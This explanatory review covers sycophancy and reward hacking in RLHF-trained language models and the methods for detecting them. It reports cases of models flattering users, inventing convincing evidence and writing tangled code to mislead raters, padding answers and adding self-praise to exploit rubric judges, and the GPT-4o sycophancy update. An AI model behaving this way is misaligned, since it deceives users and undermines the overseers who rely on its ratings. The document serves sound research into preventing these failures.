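Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them when they need to hear something else. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and reward models favour it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they had a language model write 4,096 replies intended to agree with the user, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

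The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred a reply that agreed with a user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeable reply over the explanation 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers also compared each agreeable reply with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they were not simply favoring agreement with their own views. They also had no internet access, so the experiment shows how people judge when they cannot look up the facts. Each agreeable reply had been selected from many candidates for its high score, which probably made it more convincing than an ordinary sycophantic reply.

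Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of the preference in ordinary training data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the human choice from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced others.

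More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement depends on who rates the responses and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

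On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so not every group of raters repeats this error. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and responses, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Still, a developer worried about sycophancy would probably learn more from raters recruited and instructed like those in Community Alignment than from another sample of Arena voters.

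AI judges can acquire the same bias from a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised these values and against matching rubrics that suppressed them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained against the rubrics that emphasised the values.

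### Calculating a false positive rate

A rater's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves. Calculating it requires answers whose correctness the developer already knows. In this invented example, a policy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training:

| Answers | Number | Approved before training | Approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
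| Correct | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 16 | 26 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approved, rises from 40% (16/40) before training to 65% (26/40) afterwards. A developer who saw only the approval rate rise from 70% to 80% would think the policy had improved. Before training, 23% of the approved answers were wrong (16 of 70), but that figure also depends on how often the policy is right.

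Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the rater approves and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f, \qquad a = \frac{\text{approval} - f}{t - f}.$$

Suppose accuracy had instead fallen to 50% during training. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.65$, approval would be 77.5%, still higher than before. The second formula recovers the true accuracy, since $(0.775 - 0.65)/(0.9 - 0.65) = 0.5$. But a developer who used the old false positive rate of 0.4 would estimate accuracy at 75% and report a 15-point gain instead of a 10-point loss.

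The developer therefore has to measure the false positive rate again on the trained policy's own answers. With 40 wrong answers, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 8 points, and reducing that to 2.5 points takes nearly 400 wrong answers.

### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training changed raters' false positive rates on two tasks. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice in writing. The other used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, which check a program's output on given inputs.

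The reading task used two reward models to train policies. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. The programming task rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with raters' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

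The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters did not know which policy had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false positive rates only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong.

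| Task and reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming, while correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Between 71% and 90% of raters in each experiment made more errors on the trained policy's answers, so the increase did not come from a few gullible raters. The raters tried at least as hard on the trained policy's answers, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

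The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, and raters' false positive rates rose much less. The problem therefore came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

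### Bugs in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but not the passage, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

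The policy also saw only the opening of each passage, cut to about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened passages. On those questions, the policy could do little except guess and make the guess sound good, and neither reward model could penalise it for that.

Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, and again the reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy passed 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

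In their follow-up experiment, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the new model or prompts were enough to stop the decline.

The critique leaves much unchallenged. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings or retrain policies with the task-specific reward model or on programming. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that a limit on output length might have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

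In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately used flawed reward models. They withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and they said common training software also shortens inputs. They still call the behaviour unintended because they neither prompted the policies to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, though they concede that people could define "unintended" differently.

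The reply justifies using a weak reward model better than it justifies using a policy that cannot see the evidence. Even a hurried rater could search the passage for a quotation. Raters did approve more wrong answers from these trained policies, and that measurement is still valid. But the reading results provide little evidence of how often RLHF misleads people when the policy and reward model have the information they need. The programming result is stronger because the policy saw most problems in full and the reward resembled what raters checked. However, it comes from ten raters and one small model, and nobody has yet repeated it with the bugs fixed.

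### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the user ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

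Before release, the model did well on most offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed datasets. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release evaluations measured it. Given the good test results and the vague objection from some testers, the company released the update.

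The A/B tests used new people in real conversations, which most held-out evaluations do not. But the tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings will favour it in both training and testing. The expert testers instead looked at whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended in its published guidelines.

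The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try models early and comment on them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

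If testers can block a release, a mistaken hunch can delay a good model. Asking them to save the conversations that bothered them would reduce these delays, since others could then look for the same problem and build a test for it.

### Reducing rater error

Answers with verified errors help a developer tell raters' mistakes from differences in taste and measure false positive rates. The main drawback is the work of verifying them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) inserted bugs into code and measured how often reviewers caught them. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the errors a policy learns to make, so some test answers should come from the current policy. To test for sycophancy, the developer can write prompts that contain a user's false claim and check whether the policy corrects it.

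Domain experts know more than other raters but are scarce and expensive, and there is little evidence on how much they reduce this kind of error. McAleese and colleagues report that their contractors had considerable Python experience but sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task required. The programmers in the APPS experiment were also experienced, yet they approved nearly half of the trained policy's wrong programs. That experiment did not compare raters of different ability, so it cannot show how much better specialists would have done.

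In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each checked an early GPT-4 model's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and earned $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 in total before bonuses. The model was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 73–74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

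If the freelancers had accepted every answer, their false positive rate would have been 100%, which is why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker. They also saw the model's answer before starting their research, so they may have looked mainly for evidence that supported it. A developer could have raters research the question before seeing the answer, though this experiment did not test that.

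The form of AI assistance matters. In the code experiment, AI critics caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task. But when Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers a list of research questions written by the model that had supplied the answers, accuracy did not improve.

In their other, more encouraging experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot about difficult problems, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were not significantly more accurate overall, and their probability estimates were worse, but they were right more often when the chatbot's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

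An AI assistant that helps raters can make the same mistakes as the policy, particularly if both come from the same model. It can also flag errors that aren't there, so the developer should check how often assisted raters reject correct answers as well as how often they approve wrong ones.

Asking people to rate advice again once they know how it turned out can expose advice that only sounded good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people, who used a shopping chatbot to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. One version of the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings from a simulated customer. People initially gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5, but after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65. Another version was trained on ratings given after the simulated customer saw the outcome,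 and its average barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. The initial ratings were almost identical, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed this difference. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in another shopping test, where RLHF raised satisfaction ratings but also made four kinds of misleading language more common.

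Real outcomes take time, and they depend on luck and the user's own choices as well as the advice. The shoppers learned the result within minutes because the researchers had invented the products. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

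## Tracking the gap between training reward and independent scores

Real outcomes usually arrive too late to guide a training run that lasts a few days. To catch over-optimisation in time to stop the run, a developer can regularly score the policy with both the judge that supplies the training reward and an independent judge, and compare how the two scores change.

### Setting up the two curves

The developer sets aside prompts that training will never use. Every 20 steps or so, the current policy answers all of them, and the training judge and an independent judge score the same answers. The developer then plots each judge's average score against the training step. The training judge's average is the proxy reward, and the independent judge's is the gold score. Because both judges can be wrong, people should also rate some of the answers from a few checkpoints.

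The prompts and sampling settings have to stay the same throughout, and the length limit should match real use. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of one model, each against a different judge using the same medical rubrics. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the copy trained against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 20.8% on HealthBench prompts, while the untrained model scored 26.6%. But 97% of that copy's answers had hit the limit. In the main test, which allowed much longer answers, all five copies beat the untrained model.

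It also helps to save every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitored training with 703 science prompts. Nearly half of these also appeared in the training data, so they took their published results from saved answers to the other 368. Saved answers also help when a judge model is retired, as Anthropic has done with the main evaluation judge in *QUBRIC* (2026). A developer can then re-score the early checkpoints with a replacement instead of joining curves from two judges.

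### Reading the curves

The size of the proxy-gold gap means little by itself, because some judges are more lenient than others. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate the same answers to factual questions, and the average ratings were about 0.64 and 0.86. If one model had been the training judge and the other the independent judge, the gap would have been about 0.22 without any reward hacking.

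Standardising the scores puts them in the same units. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured proxy and gold scores in standard deviations, using a shared set of answers written before reinforcement learning. They then calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

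The gap can be measured as the share of the increase in proxy reward that is not matched by an increase in the gold score. If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 standard deviations and the gold score by 0.9, the share is 55%. It exceeds 100% if the gold score falls. At the end of reinforcement learning, the average share ranged from 41% to 66%, depending on the policy and reward model. In one run, the share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

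The direction of the gold curve is easier to interpret than the gap. Write $q(t)$ for the policy's real quality at step $t$ and $b(t)$ for the gold judge's bias:

$$\text{gold}(t) = q(t) + b(t).$$

If the bias in the gold score is constant, the score falls only when quality falls. Some biases do stay constant during optimisation. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation did not increase this advantage.

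Other biases vary with the answers being judged. In *Autorubric*, two judges graded reports from three AI research tools. The more lenient judge's scores were 15 points higher for OpenAI's tool, 12 for Google's and only 4 for xAI's. A policy's style can also change a great deal during training. Suppose better quality adds 3 points to the gold score, but the answers also get longer and the gold judge's bias against length subtracts 5. The gold score falls by 2, which looks like over-optimisation even though quality has risen. Human ratings from before and after an apparent peak can help show whether quality declined.

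A policy's behaviour can also change while the gold curve stays flat. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling. Yet policies trained against one reward model left 67–98% of simple factual questions unanswered, compared with 10–21% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against another invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies at least 97% of the time. The evaluation prompts rarely asked about things that do not exist, so these inventions had little effect on the average gold score.

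### The gold score falls on medical and science prompts

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score. Every 20 steps, both models graded Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from two benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science). The benchmark rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

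On the medical prompts, the gold score and the proxy reward both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On the science prompts, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps, so it did not reflect the drop in gold scores.

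The decline could have come from changes in the gold judge's errors, so the researchers looked at individual criteria. At step 600, the training judge gave credit that the gold judge withheld on 41.5% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. This is good evidence that the answers really had got worse, though the medical decline was only about 3 points on average over the last 200 steps. In science, every late answer also hit the length limit, so part of the steeper fall there may come from unfinished answers.

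### Rubric dropout

The same criteria earn reward at every training step, so once the policy finds a shortcut for satisfying one, it can keep using it. Yang and colleagues made the reward less predictable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. Their training algorithm compares 16 responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average. To keep the comparison fair, they scored all 16 on the same remaining criteria. They always used the full rubric for evaluation.

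Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points because it meets one extra criterion worth 4, and another leads by 4 because it meets four extra criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore adds more noise to the reward for a one-criterion trick, which may slow the policy in learning it. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

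Removing half the criteria raised the policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The peak score rose by about 2 points in science and hardly changed in medicine, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. The science policy still lost 16 points after its peak and finished near 53%. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a much higher score, about 67%.

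The researchers ran most settings only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which they trained twice with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2%, 3 points above the run without dropout, but the other averaged 23.1%, no better than without it. The medical gains may therefore be noise. The 7-point science gain is harder to dismiss, especially since the two smaller science policies also improved.

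Dropout is weaker when several criteria state the same requirement. One medical rubric has three criteria about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, though the largest difference was against the weaker of the two medical runs above.

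### The exploitation rate

A gap between averages combines everything the policy has learned since the start with any bias from before training. To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the three-model panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria, while the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

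Every 25 steps, they calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Here is an invented example with ten criteria of equal weight:

| Criteria | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Met | Met | 3 |
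| 4 | Met | Met | 0 |
| 5, 6 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| 7 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| 8, 9 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| 10 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The proxy reward has risen from 4 to 9 out of 10. Criteria 5 to 9 are newly credited, and the whole panel rejects criteria 8 and 9, so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Criterion 4 doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. Criterion 7 doesn't count as exploitation because one panel member accepts it. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative. If criteria 8 and 9 had twice the weight of the others, the rate would be 4/7, or 57%.

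Under the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, had the same problem. Their medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

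The rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting the judge any faster. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria between two checkpoints, 40 of them wrongly, so the rate is 40%. If real improvement then slows, the judge might newly credit only 60 criteria by the next checkpoint, again 40 of them wrongly. The rate would rise to 67%, although the number of wrong credits stayed the same. A developer should therefore plot that number as well as the rate.

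Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort by cause about 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as recommending a treatment without the required warning. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without its required explanation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general topic match instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge of the same kind will probably still make some of each.

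Scores on HealthBench support the panel's verdict. GPT-4.1 graded responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and recognising failures and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75, so by this test the panel was no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the others on at least 95% of criteria. This figure is not directly comparable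 with macro-F1, but the gap between them suggests that the panel members share some errors, which is a reason to have people rate a sample of answers.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed the self-internalisation gap, a measure that doesn't need a judge. It compares the probability the policy assigns to an answer when it is given the rubric with the probability it assigns when it is given only the prompt.

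For each of 300 prompts $x$, the policy first writes ten answers $y$ with the rubric $C$ in view. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, of each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the answers it would give with the rubric without seeing it. Closing the gap is a sensible target only if those answers are good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them at 75–83%, compared with 25–38% for the policy's ordinary answers.

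The correlation between this gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. Two curves that mostly rise will correlate strongly even if they are barely related, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The two measures peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. Under the weak judge, the training reward never indicated a good time to stop.

In medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint by the self-internalisation gap gave up at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while choosing by training reward gave up between 0.45 and 1.81 points. But the gap is measured against answers written for the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric itself is wrong.

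### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with those from the policy trained against the strong judge in medicine. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy also did well on every other measure that used a rubric.

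The judges without the rubric also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7. The trained policy gained 1.1 points on completeness but lost 0.9 on factual correctness, 1.1 on relevance, 2.9 on conciseness and 1.0 overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding unwanted content. For example, a rubric might give nine points for specific facts and one for having no errors. An answer that adds two correct facts and a false one then gains two points and loses at most one, and adding another false statement does not lower the score further. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 52% to 50%. This evidence is correlational,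 since the researchers did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria.

The judges in the second comparison had no rubric, but their prompt still included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A prompt that emphasised thoroughness might have given a closer result. The preference for the original model was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, at about 57% of the cases where both kinds of judging produced a winner.

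Gains from training with a rubric can also appear in independent scores. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined retrieval results with a rubric based on experts' explanations. A separate, unchanged model then wrote answers from the documents found. Two judges from other model families, without the rubric, rated these answers about one point higher on a 100-point scale than answers from a policy trained on retrieval results alone. The trained model wrote only the query, so it could not earn reward by padding the answer.

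### A ladder of independence

These results suggest an order for the checks, in which each one removes another thing that the evaluation has in common with training:

| Evaluation | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge and rubrics, new prompts | Memorised answers to training prompts | Anything the training judge wrongly credits |
| New judge, same rubrics | Criteria that the training judge wrongly credits | Faults that the rubrics ignore |
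| New judge, no rubric | Padding, false claims and other omitted faults | Mistakes that language models share |
| Human raters, no rubric | Mistakes that people notice and models do not | Mistakes that people share with the models |

All four evaluations should use the same answers. The developer should suspect the training judge if a score drops when a new judge applies the same rubrics, and the rubric if the verdict reverses only when the rubric is removed. If the prompts, judge and rubrics all changed at once, the developer would learn that something was wrong but not what to fix. Yang and colleagues used new prompts and new rubrics, but both judges applied those rubrics to the same answers, so the gap they measured isolates the difference between the judges.

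Human raters belong in the last step only if they assess the whole answer. If they only check it against the training rubric, they can correct the judge's verdicts, but they will also miss problems the rubric doesn't cover.

### Finding when the hacking began

Once training reward and independent scores separate, the developer needs to know which behaviour caused the gap and when it started. Methods for finding out are hard to test on ordinary training runs because nobody knows the true cause or starting point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs with a known flaw. One judge scored answers normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, a warm closing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the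 eight runs, which covered medical questions and general instructions.

They defined onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals had both crossed their thresholds. One was the average bonus, where 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earned it. The other was how often the feature appeared among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. In the medical run, onset came at step 68 for warm closings and step 460 for self-praise. Features that already tended to accompany good answers early in training spread sooner. Onset was not always sharp. For the fixed layout, it ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds.

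The researchers then gave a language-model agent the training logs, with the bonus and the normal judge's scores removed. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Most of the error came from the fixed layout, where the agent's estimate still fell within the range. A simpler monitor, which read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the proxy reward didn't help.

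The agent succeeded by comparing early and late answers, guessing what had changed, measuring how common the suspected feature was at a few checkpoints, and narrowing the search. People can do the same, and with 60 saved checkpoints, repeatedly halving the interval takes about six rounds if the feature becomes steadily more common. An exploratory version that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints recognised the hacking but placed its onset at step 631 instead of 116.

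The agent sometimes found roughly the right time but gave the wrong explanation. In one run, it blamed longer answers when the bonus was for closing phrases such as "feel free". All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one planted feature that was fairly easy to see, whereas a gradual loss of accuracy would leave fewer traces in the wording.

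In these runs, the choice of gold evaluation also changed which policy looked better. The policy that learned self-praise while training on general instructions scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the same tricks raised its scores from the Arena-Hard judge.

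### A stopping rule that allows for noise

A developer who stops training at the first dip in the gold score will often stop too early. To judge whether a dip is more than noise, the developer can subtract each prompt's score at the best checkpoint from its score at the current one. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ prompts, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With an illustrative $s$ of 25 points, the standard error is 1.4 points for 300 prompts and 0.8 for 1,000. A 3-point decline, like the one on the medical prompts, would be about twice the standard error with 300 prompts and nearly four times with 1,000.

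A reasonable rule is to stop if the gold score is more than two standard errors below its best value at two evaluations in a row, or if it has not reached a new high for three evaluations. The second condition matters because quality may level off instead of falling. In one run by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold score peaked at step 370 and the later drop was not significant, so a rule that required a significant drop would never have stopped the run. Nearly all of the proxy's gain after step 370 came without a matching gain in the gold score.

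The HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues, who evaluated every 50 steps, can be used to test the rule. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and was 0.2, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.5 points below that peak at the next five evaluations. None of these drops exceeds two standard errors if the standard error is 0.8, but the second condition would end the run at step 350. Under the strong judge, the score kept reaching new highs until step 350, and the rule would let the run continue to step 450, the last evaluation.

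A slowly improving policy can also go three evaluations without a new high by chance. The developer should save the state needed to resume training, then compare the best and latest checkpoints on fresh prompts. Fresh prompts are necessary in any case because luck partly determines which checkpoint looks best. If the comparison shows no clear difference, the earlier checkpoint is safer because the policy has had less time to exploit the reward. Human raters should compare the two checkpoints before release, especially if the gold judge uses the same rubrics as the training judge.

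A developer has to monitor each run because the stopping point from one run doesn't reliably predict when to stop the next. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks, reports that when hacking becomes detectable depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack.

### What each signal costs

Cost is the main reason for training with a weak judge. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, while the strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 and $15. If grading one answer requires reading 3,000 tokens and writing 1,000, it costs about a tenth of a cent with the weak judge and 2.4 cents with the strong one. A run of 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, would then cost about $650 to grade with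 the weak judge and $14,700 with the strong one.

Evaluation involves far fewer answers than training. Grading 1,000 answers at each of 30 checkpoints would cost about $720 with the strong judge and about $2,160 with a panel of three similarly priced judges. A cheaper independent judge may detect a large decline but miss a small one. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the three research tools in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a fifth of the cost, but the difference between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude.

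Measuring the self-internalisation gap doesn't require paying a judge, but the policy has to write 3,000 extra answers per checkpoint, and the developer needs access to the policy's token probabilities. The log-reading agent used by Wang, Hao and colleagues cost about 5 cents per run, while general coding agents doing the same job cost up to $1.56.

Human evaluation is by far the most expensive option. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per answer. At that rate, checking 300 answers from each of two checkpoints would cost $10,500, and checking 300 from each of the 30 checkpoints would cost $157,500.

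## Red-teaming the reward function for behaviour it should penalise

Tracking the gap between training reward and independent scores reveals reward hacking only after the policy has started doing it. Before training, a developer can look for weaknesses in the reward function that a policy could exploit by giving it deliberately bad responses and checking whether they score well.

Red-teaming usually means searching for prompts that make the policy respond badly. Red-teaming the reward function means searching for bad responses that score higher than good responses to the same prompt. These responses need not come from the policy, which is useful because a policy that never flatters users today can learn to do so if flattery earns reward. Good responses that score too low also count as failures, since training will steer the policy away from them.

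### Response pairs that differ in one behaviour

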